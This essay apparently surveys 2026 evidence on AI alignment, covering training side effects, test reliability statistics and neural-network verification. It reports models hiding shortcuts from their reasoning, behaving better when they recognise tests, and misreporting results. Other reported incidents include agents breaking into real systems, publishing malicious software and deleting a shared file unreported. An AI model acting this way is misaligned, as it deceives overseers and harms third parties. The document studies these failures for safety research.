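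In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The earlier work also found that the obvious kind of training didn't carry over well. Training can change a model too narrowly even with many good examples, though a few bad ones can change it too broadly. The persona explanation is consistent with both, because an assistant that refuses to blackmail anyone in a thousand similar stories might have good values or might only have learned to recognise that sort of story. Good values are the more likely explanation when the examples include reasons.

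However, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found fixes that carried over better than Lindsey's assessment might suggest. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had public tests, so the agents could try a method, measure the result and try again, whereas nobody has a comparable score for good character in general.

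### A penalty on the wrong text

Sometimes a side effect is easy to foresee once someone notices what the training rewards. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run that went wrong. The run penalized shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without properly doing the task, but the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by continuing to take them without mentioning them.

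*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the problem was getting much better.

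In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the direction of the effect was unsurprising, because OpenAI researchers had deliberately produced it in an experiment published in March 2025 and had advised developers not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Google follows that policy and cited the accident as an example of why.

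### Explanation and prediction

When Betley's team announced emergent misalignment, it looked like one of Loosemore's inexplicable mechanisms. About four months later, Wang and colleagues had explained it in detail and could use their explanation to turn the effect up or down. Subliminal learning can be explained from the rule for updating the weights. These cases count against the claim that no relation between the parts of such a system and its behaviour can be derived.

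These results fit a weaker version of Loosemore's view much better. Researchers found the toxic persona by comparing models and experimenting on them, as he would have expected, and not by deriving it from the arithmetic of single units. Like the designer in his argument, Kutasov and colleagues had to work backwards from the good behaviour they wanted in Claude to examples that would produce it. Their guess that reasons matter more than actions proved useful, but they had to test many sets of examples to learn how useful.

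Some researchers have begun to predict effects before they happen. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. In the simplest case, each kind of answer spreads in proportion to its average reward. If that reward is 0.6 for answers with some trait and 0.5 for the rest, each round of training multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.2, and a trait that starts in 10% of answers reaches about 41% after ten rounds. Real models are harder to predict because training that rewards one trait may also spread others, as when training on bad advice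 about cars led to suggestions of bank robbery.

Researchers can often predict the direction in which a familiar kind of training will change a model, but they can't yet predict the size of the change or list all the side effects of training on a new set of examples. Wang and colleagues knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and had questions that reliably brought it out. When they searched for changed features using only the fine-tuning examples, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features still ranked among the top 100, few enough for a person to inspect. But they didn't show how to tell, without the test questions, which of the 100 would cause harm.

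## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Since developers can't list every side effect of training, they test the finished model before release. Good results put an upper bound on how often the model is likely to fail in use, but only if use resembles the tests and the model behaves the same way in both. Events in 2026 gave reasons to doubt both conditions.

### Three divided by the number of trials

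Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than this, fewer than one in 20 sets of *n* tests would show no failures. In this sense, testers who see no failures can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

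If a model completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. For a model used a million times a day, that is 300 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction *d*, the limit rises to 3/(*dn*), so missing a quarter of failures raises it from 300 a day to 400. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its test records. Because the monitor may miss some cases, the institute treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

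But the most important assumption is that use resembles the test. Suppose that 1% of the million daily uses are of a kind the testers never tried, and that the model fails in a tenth of those and nowhere else. It would then fail 1,000 times a day, more than three times the supposed limit. A million more clean trials of the kinds already tested would lower that limit to about three failures a day, but the model would still fail 1,000 times a day.

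### Almost the same question

A model may answer one question perfectly and fail another that looks nearly identical, so it is hard to judge whether use resembles a test. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four. Within each group, the researchers changed names, layout or the order of clauses but kept the logic the same and aimed for equal difficulty.

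Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The questions came in groups of four, and the researchers used the answers to estimate how often a model would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each question in a group four times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but by this estimate they would get all 16 right in only 86% of groups on average.

This is a strict standard. People who answered one question from each group were right 91% of the time, and someone with that chance on each of 16 independent tries would get all 16 right only about one time in five. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. The scores therefore don't show how often models fail at everyday work.

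The failures are distributed irregularly. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the groups where the model failed at all, it failed on just one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly all six times. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version of the question, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. On the other three versions, the models gave 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts. The researchers had checked by hand that the versions shared the same logic and had unambiguous answers, so there was no obvious sign that one was harder. A tester who happened to try one of the other three would have estimated a failure rate of about 3%, when the rate on the hard version was 72%.

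Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the missed groups to questions that a model always got wrong, and half to questions it got wrong only sometimes. The split varies greatly between models. Their scores imply that when GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best model, gets a question wrong, it would also get it wrong on three more tries about 95% of the time. The figure is about 60% for GPT-6.2 Sol, which came second, and about 50% for the weakest model.

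This affects how testers should count their trials. Asking 100 questions 100 times each produces 10,000 answers, but not 10,000 independent trials of how the model handles new questions. If the model's errors repeat as reliably as GPT-6.2 Astra's, those answers provide little more information than 100 independent trials would, and the 95% limit is closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

### Models that recognise a test

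A model that can tell tests from real work might behave well only in the tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined what Anthropic reported about it in the system card it published with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

For each transcript from Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looked for signs of awareness, and a judge gave a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the awareness to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models.

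cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a serious omission, because the effect could go either way. A model that suspects a test may be more careful, or it may take more risks because it thinks no one can get hurt. The 43% shows that awareness often affects the results but not whether they look too good or too bad.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect directly. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains. The experiment used a task that offers an obvious way to cheat. With the original instructions, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, the rate fell to 7%.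 The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

If Fable 5.2 always recognised tests and never mistook real work for one, a tester would see about one-fifth of the cheating that users would get. However, peralice calls the result very tentative. It comes from a single artificial task and a couple of days' work, and telling a model that it is being tested isn't the same as letting it work that out for itself. The model may also have suspected a test in some of the runs without the extra line, in which case 34% underestimates how often it would cheat if it suspected nothing.

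The same post also covers a wider set of tasks. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of these environments, and peralice briefly thought that Anthropic might have solved the problem. But on closer inspection, the model had sometimes misreported the numbers in its solutions. It also exploited accidental flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. In peralice's view, the model had improved greatly only at leaving recognisable traps alone.

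When developers can't rely on tests, they depend more on watching the model in use, which is also becoming harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving system are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

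### Tests that turned out to be real

The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 involved almost the reverse problem, in which models treated real systems as part of a test. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that several of Anthropic's most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a test.

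Anthropic later published a long analysis of its own incidents, having found four by then. In each, Claude had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that outside organisations installed, then got into a real company's database. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation.

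In July, Anthropic had largely accepted that explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It then reran the model from various points in the record, changing the evidence it saw. When the evidence that the system was real was clearer, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it acted much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the earlier history, were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing its task.

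An unreleased research model behaved better in its original run, where it realised that its target was real and immediately stopped the attack. But it continued in most of the reruns, so its good conduct may have been luck. Anyone who had seen only the original run would have judged the model too favourably.

Anthropic's audits before release didn't reveal that misbehaviour this serious was possible. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. This is the problem of the untested 1%, and Anthropic says that building tests representative of a system's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

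Mythos 5 also misbehaved in a test run by the British institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation and found that the model often attacked people even when, asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

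These cases show why a single failure rate can be misleading. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as bad as its four. That suggests an extremely low rate, but most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to behave that way. In the British test, which gave the model both an opportunity and a reason, the rate was 21%.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether newer models have improved because of better training or because they recognise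 tests. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. More simulations of the same kind can't settle the disagreement, because a model that recognises simulations would do well in them under either explanation.

### Large differences between models

Tests are more useful for comparing models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that they don't end up in training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

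The table sets these rates, partly as InternetUA reported them, beside the results that Kelly and colleagues obtained on easy questions.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 4.1% |
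| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% |

A model's reliability on easy questions is a poor guide to how often it cheats. Gemini 4 Neon is far more reliable than Claude Opus 5.5 but cheats about twice as often. The company that made a model isn't much of a guide either, since the cheating rates of the three Google models range from 8% to almost 63%.

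Large differences between models' cheating rates in tests are very useful to a company choosing an agent for unsupervised work. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, and it would be surprising if that order reversed in real work. Smaller differences are less reliable. Gray Swan found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated at the same rate, 4.1%, but on peralice's tasks the rates were about 10% for Fable and 30% for Opus. Both results may be correct, because a cheating rate depends on the tasks as well as the model.

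### A steady aim or a hot mess

Yudkowsky expects a highly capable system to fail by steadily pursuing a goal that its makers didn't intend. If a mind is instead a complex system, with many interacting influences and no single aim in control, its mistakes might well differ from one run to the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure is more common.

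They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely individual results scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way, and 1 if its results scatter around an average that is correct.

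For programming tasks, they recorded whether the model's code passed each of a set of automatic checks, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose there are four checks, and two agents each pass three of them on every attempt. The first agent always fails the last check, so its result is always (1, 1, 1, 0) and its variance is zero. The second agent fails one check chosen at random on each attempt, so its average result is (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75). Averaged over the four checks, its squared bias is 0.25² = 0.0625 and its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Both agents have a total error of 0.25, but variance accounts for none of the first agent's error and 75% of the second's.

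Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. In every setting, incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same task were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally successful, so the rise wasn't simply because harder tasks take longer.

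The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the second trend as noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

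Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, without affecting the bias. But an agent acting in the world usually can't undo its actions and average them. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The study is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than this conclusion suggests. Its tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models had been trained towards roughly the right objective, whereas Yudkowsky worries about systems that learn a different one. The researchers acknowledge that if developers specify the training objective badly, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. They also needed a known correct result to calculate bias, so they couldn't measure it for open-ended behaviour,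 where a hidden goal would matter most.

The incoherence measure does not show why a model fails. If a model passes a single check with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the share of error due to variance is exactly *p*. A model that behaves well 99 times in 100 therefore scores 99% on incoherence, whether its one failure was a random slip or the result of a consistent aim that only rarely called for bad behaviour.

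In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 did serious harm about 80% of the time, so variance would account for only 20% of the error. In the British test it misbehaved in 21% of runs, so variance would account for 79%. Much the same misconduct looks like steady bias in the first test and scattered error in the second because the circumstances of the first brought it out more often.

This drawback can't explain the finding about long reasoning, because longer attempts at a given task weren't more successful. It might explain part of the increase with size on hard questions, where larger models also improved fastest. The models in the study were much weaker than those of late 2026. In Anthropic's incidents, each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models kept trying to complete the exercise. Evidently, newer systems can sometimes keep pursuing an aim through a long series of actions.

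But in those incidents the models were pursuing the legitimate task they had been given, and they continued past the point where they should have stopped. Anthropic found no goals beyond that task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Mythos 5 did, however, explain away evidence that it was doing harm. The incidents come closest to Yudkowsky's warning that a system searching for a way to succeed will find one its makers forgot to forbid. They fit neither a system with a hidden goal of its own nor one whose errors have no direction.

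### What a developer can conclude from a clean test

A developer who sees no failures in *n* varied, independent trials can conclude that the model probably fails less than 3/*n* of the time on the same kind of work, provided that the model can't distinguish the trials from real use. The acceptable limit depends on how much harm a failure could do. A limit of 300 mistakes a day may be fine for a model that counts objects in photographs, but it is far too high for an agent that could attack other people's computers.

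The developer can check parts of the assumption. Comparing a sample of real requests with the test questions would show what the tests left out. Running the same test with and without signs that it is a test, as peralice did, would show how much the model's awareness of being tested affects the result. If the two versions give different rates, the higher one is the safer estimate of the rate in use. If the rates are the same, the developer has some reason to trust the test, but only for the kinds of signs that were varied.

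Bad results are much stronger evidence than good ones, because one failure proves that a model can fail in that way, but even thousands of successes don't establish what it will do elsewhere. A model's written statement that it believes it is in a simulation is a weak reason to discount its misbehaviour, since Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

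The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release remains necessary but can't be the main means of control. The statistics support this. A reasonable amount of testing can rule out common failures in familiar situations, and tests can show that one model is much worse than another. But they can't establish that an agent with dangerous powers will almost never misuse them, so a developer who grants those powers needs another reason to think it won't, or a way to limit the damage if it does.

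## How much of a trained network can be proved or understood

A proof of safety would be a much better reason to trust an agent with dangerous powers than a clean test result, because a proof covers every case in its range. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, since a developer needs it for only one network. Researchers can already prove some properties of real networks, but these are much simpler than "this agent will do no harm".

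### Bounds that loosen with depth

Take a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each of which can be anything from 0 to 1. Its first layer has two units:

*p* = *x* + *y* and *q* = max(0, *x* − *y*).

Every later layer applies the same two formulas to the *p* and *q* of the previous layer. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *p* stays below some limit.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which records only the lowest and highest value each unit could have. In the first layer, *p* lies between 0 and 2 and *q* between 0 and 1. The second layer's *p* is their sum, so it must lie between 0 and 3. This bound is correct but looser than necessary, because the first layer's *p* reaches 2 only if *x* and *y* are both 1, while *q* reaches 1 only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. The second layer's *p* never exceeds 2. The gap between the computed bounds and the true range widens as the network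 gets deeper.

| Layer | Limit on *p* from interval arithmetic | True maximum of *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 144 | 32 |
| 20 | 17,711 | 1,024 |

If the specification says that *p* must stay below 2,000 at layer 20, the network meets it, but interval arithmetic can't prove this.

Engineers can do better by bounding each unit with a formula in *x* and *y* instead of a number. When *z* is between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2. The second layer's *p* is therefore at most

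*x* + *y* + (*x* − *y* + 1)/2 = 1.5*x* + 0.5*y* + 0.5,

which is never more than 2.5. To get the exact answer, they can split the problem into two cases. If *x* is at least *y*, the second layer's *p* equals 2*x*, and otherwise it equals *x* + *y*. Neither can exceed 2.

But every unit of the max(0, *z*) kind can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the limit on the approach. *Reluplex* (2017) had introduced an algorithm that delays splitting a unit into its two cases, which let researchers check networks about ten times larger than before.

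Reluplex was tested on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype uses 45 networks of 300 units each. Each network has five inputs that describe the situation and five outputs that score the possible advice. Checking a property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

### What verifiers can handle now

These networks have since become easy to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found a violating input in the other 47. The competition has also grown. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of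 Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 13 tools competed in 2026.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bounding formulas with case-splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest, including these:

| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice obeys a rule over a range of situations | 186 of 186 |
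| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Slight pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Slight pixel changes don't alter the label | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight pixel changes don't alter the label | 123 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box of inputs gets the same class | 1,080 of 1,080 |

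Size isn't the only thing that makes a network hard to verify, since the tool did better on VGG16 than on transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain more complicated arithmetic than max(0, *z*). The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the contest left out transformer problems that a simple method could solve. For another set of problems, the designers rewrote networks so that they computed exactly the same outputs but had more units that could fall into either case, and this made the same properties harder to prove. So two networks can behave identically and still differ greatly in how easy they are to verify, which supports Wilson's hope that "causally clean" design would make proofs easier.

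Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but they lose accuracy. One network in the contest labelled 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was right and would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A wider version of the network labelled 85.4% correctly, but the proven share dropped to 60.3%. When the permitted change was four times larger, the figures for the original design fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

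The verifiers have bugs themselves. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed violation with a valid example. The winner did so once. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other tool. But those problems are a weak test for false proofs, because the designers had removed the ones with easily found violations, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

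### Why a small change isn't harm

The image properties in the table all have the same form. Given a picture *x* and a small number ε, every picture *x*′ with

|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*

must get the same label as *x*. A network that labelled every picture "dog" would satisfy this perfectly. The property also covers only the immediate neighbourhood of one picture, so it doesn't show what the network will do with a new one.

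The sentence classifiers come closer to a safety question. One helps to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Each test uses a set of generated paraphrases of one sentence. The task is to prove that every point in the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the paraphrases gets the same class. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found a violation in the other 662.

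A violation may be a point that matches no real sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proofs also cover only the small classifier, not the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers. GPT-3 has more than 40 million times as many weights as one of these classifiers.

A larger verifier wouldn't solve the problem of what to prove. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. A proof would have to cover what people do with the advice, as with the output "judge" that Melo and colleagues proposed. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Even with all the facts, people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed, and no calculation inside the network can settle that disagreement.

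### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Checking every case treats the network as a black box. Someone who knows how the network works may be able to skip most cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 very small transformers trained from different random seeds to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

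The researchers found that all the models worked in much the same way. Each model gives every number a share of its attention, and the share grows about 3.4 times larger each time the number goes up by one. It then mostly copies whatever it attends to. Given 5, 12, 20 and 21, for example, it puts about 77% of its attention on 21 and nearly all the rest on 20, so it answers 21.

They then wrote computer-assisted proofs of how often the models are right. Three of them show what understanding can achieve and what it costs:

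- Running the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92%.
- A second proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and uses the worst of these to bound the rest. It takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.
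- A third uses more of the explanation. It takes about 2 million operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

The models are equally accurate in all three cases, but the shorter proofs establish less. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than 10¹⁸ inputs to run, but the computation needed for the second proof grows only with the square of how many numbers there are. Understanding the mechanism therefore matters far more in larger problems.

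The guarantees weaken because the explanation is slightly incomplete. After the researchers had accounted for attention and copying, they were left with small irregular numbers that nobody understands. These seemed to do nothing, and deleting some of them left the accuracy almost unchanged. But a proof can't assume that they cancel out. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If they are independent, their total will typically be about 0.6, but a proof that uses only their range has to allow for 100, as interval arithmetic does. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle to larger proofs.

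Loosemore imagined a mind that was 99% understandable, with an inexplicable 1% that kept it working. In these models, the unexplained part seems to be noise that doesn't affect the answer, but it still ruins the proof. A developer who wants a guarantee therefore has to explain the noise or remove it.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge any explanation of a network, because a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. The paper cites two later studies that use the method, but it is still far from being usable on language models.

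The physicist Max Tegmark suggests avoiding the parts of a network that remain unexplained. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes an automated method that studied a network trained to add numbers, worked out its algorithm and wrote it as a Python program. His team then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, and the network may still give a different answer on some input. To benefit from the proof, people would have to run the program instead of the network. That works for addition, but nobody has extracted a program that could replace a language model.

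### Reading larger networks

Interpretability research tries to explain a learned system's behaviour from its internal workings. In large models it has mostly explained particular behaviours. For example, a "toxic persona" feature controls much of GPT-4o's emergent misalignment. Researchers can use such an explanation to change the behaviour even if it doesn't account for the rest of the model.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that their tool for tracing how one of the company's models arrived at an answer gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only part of what the model was doing. The figure depends on the prompts they chose and on what they counted as satisfying, so it doesn't measure how much of the model they understood.

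Ordinary networks are hard to read partly because the same weight takes part in many different calculations. Researchers can reduce this by forcing most of the weights to zero during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained this way. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while it still did the task. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit for the same task in an ordinary model that predicts text about equally well. When they instead deleted the circuit and kept the rest, the model became much worse at the task.

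*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually. The same isn't true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with 70 million weights that the study used for comparison.

These results suggest that some of a network's tangle comes from how it is trained and isn't needed for the task. If so, developers could choose to make their systems less knarly. But the tasks were simple, and finding small circuits for them doesn't show that complicated behaviour would also break down into readable pieces. The sparse models also have only some of an ordinary model's language ability, and no company has offered one as a leading product.

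Sparse models might still help people read ordinary ones. The 2025 study trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, and trained "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal numbers. With these bridges, layers from both models could be combined and still predict text well. A researcher could study a calculation in the sparse model and look for its counterpart in the ordinary one. The translation is only approximate, so something rare in the ordinary model could have no counterpart in the sparse one. The method is therefore better suited to suggesting explanations than to ruling out hidden behaviour.

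### A world model, a specification and a verifier

If nobody can prove much about a large network, developers might check what it proposes to do instead. This is the idea behind "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. The 17 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action.
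- A specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI's actions meet the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that they won't.

The guarantee can be useful even if the AI itself remains a black box. Steve Omohundro describes a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. The AI has to supply a proof with each proposed solution, and the gatekeeper lets the solution through only if the proof is correct.

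One set of problems in the 2026 verification contest is a small version of the scheme. A small neural network flies a simulated drone with four rotors, and the designers try to prove that the drone is stable using a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks as the system moves towards its resting state. If it always shrinks within some region, the drone will settle down from anywhere in that region. The two leading tools settled all 80 problems, proving 68 properties and finding violations of 12. A proof of stability is much stronger than one about small pixel changes, because it covers how the drone moves over time. But the world model is also a small network, trained to imitate a drone's motion, so the proofs of stability apply to a real drone only if the imitation is good enough.

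Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide. The scale for world models starts with no model and rises through simulators that nobody can inspect, models that human experts have audited, and models derived from the laws of physics. At the top level, no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from none to one that encodes everything people might want in every situation. For a drone, engineers can reach fairly high levels on both scales. For a machine that talks to people, they would also need a model of how people respond.

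The paper includes a simple formula for what happens if the world model is imperfect. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps guarantees safety in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a thousand, that is about 90% after 100 steps but only about 37% after 1,000. Even a flawless proof therefore guarantees very little over a long task unless the world model is extremely reliable.

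### The dispute over the world model

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that this makes strong guarantees unrealistic. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain software faults, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

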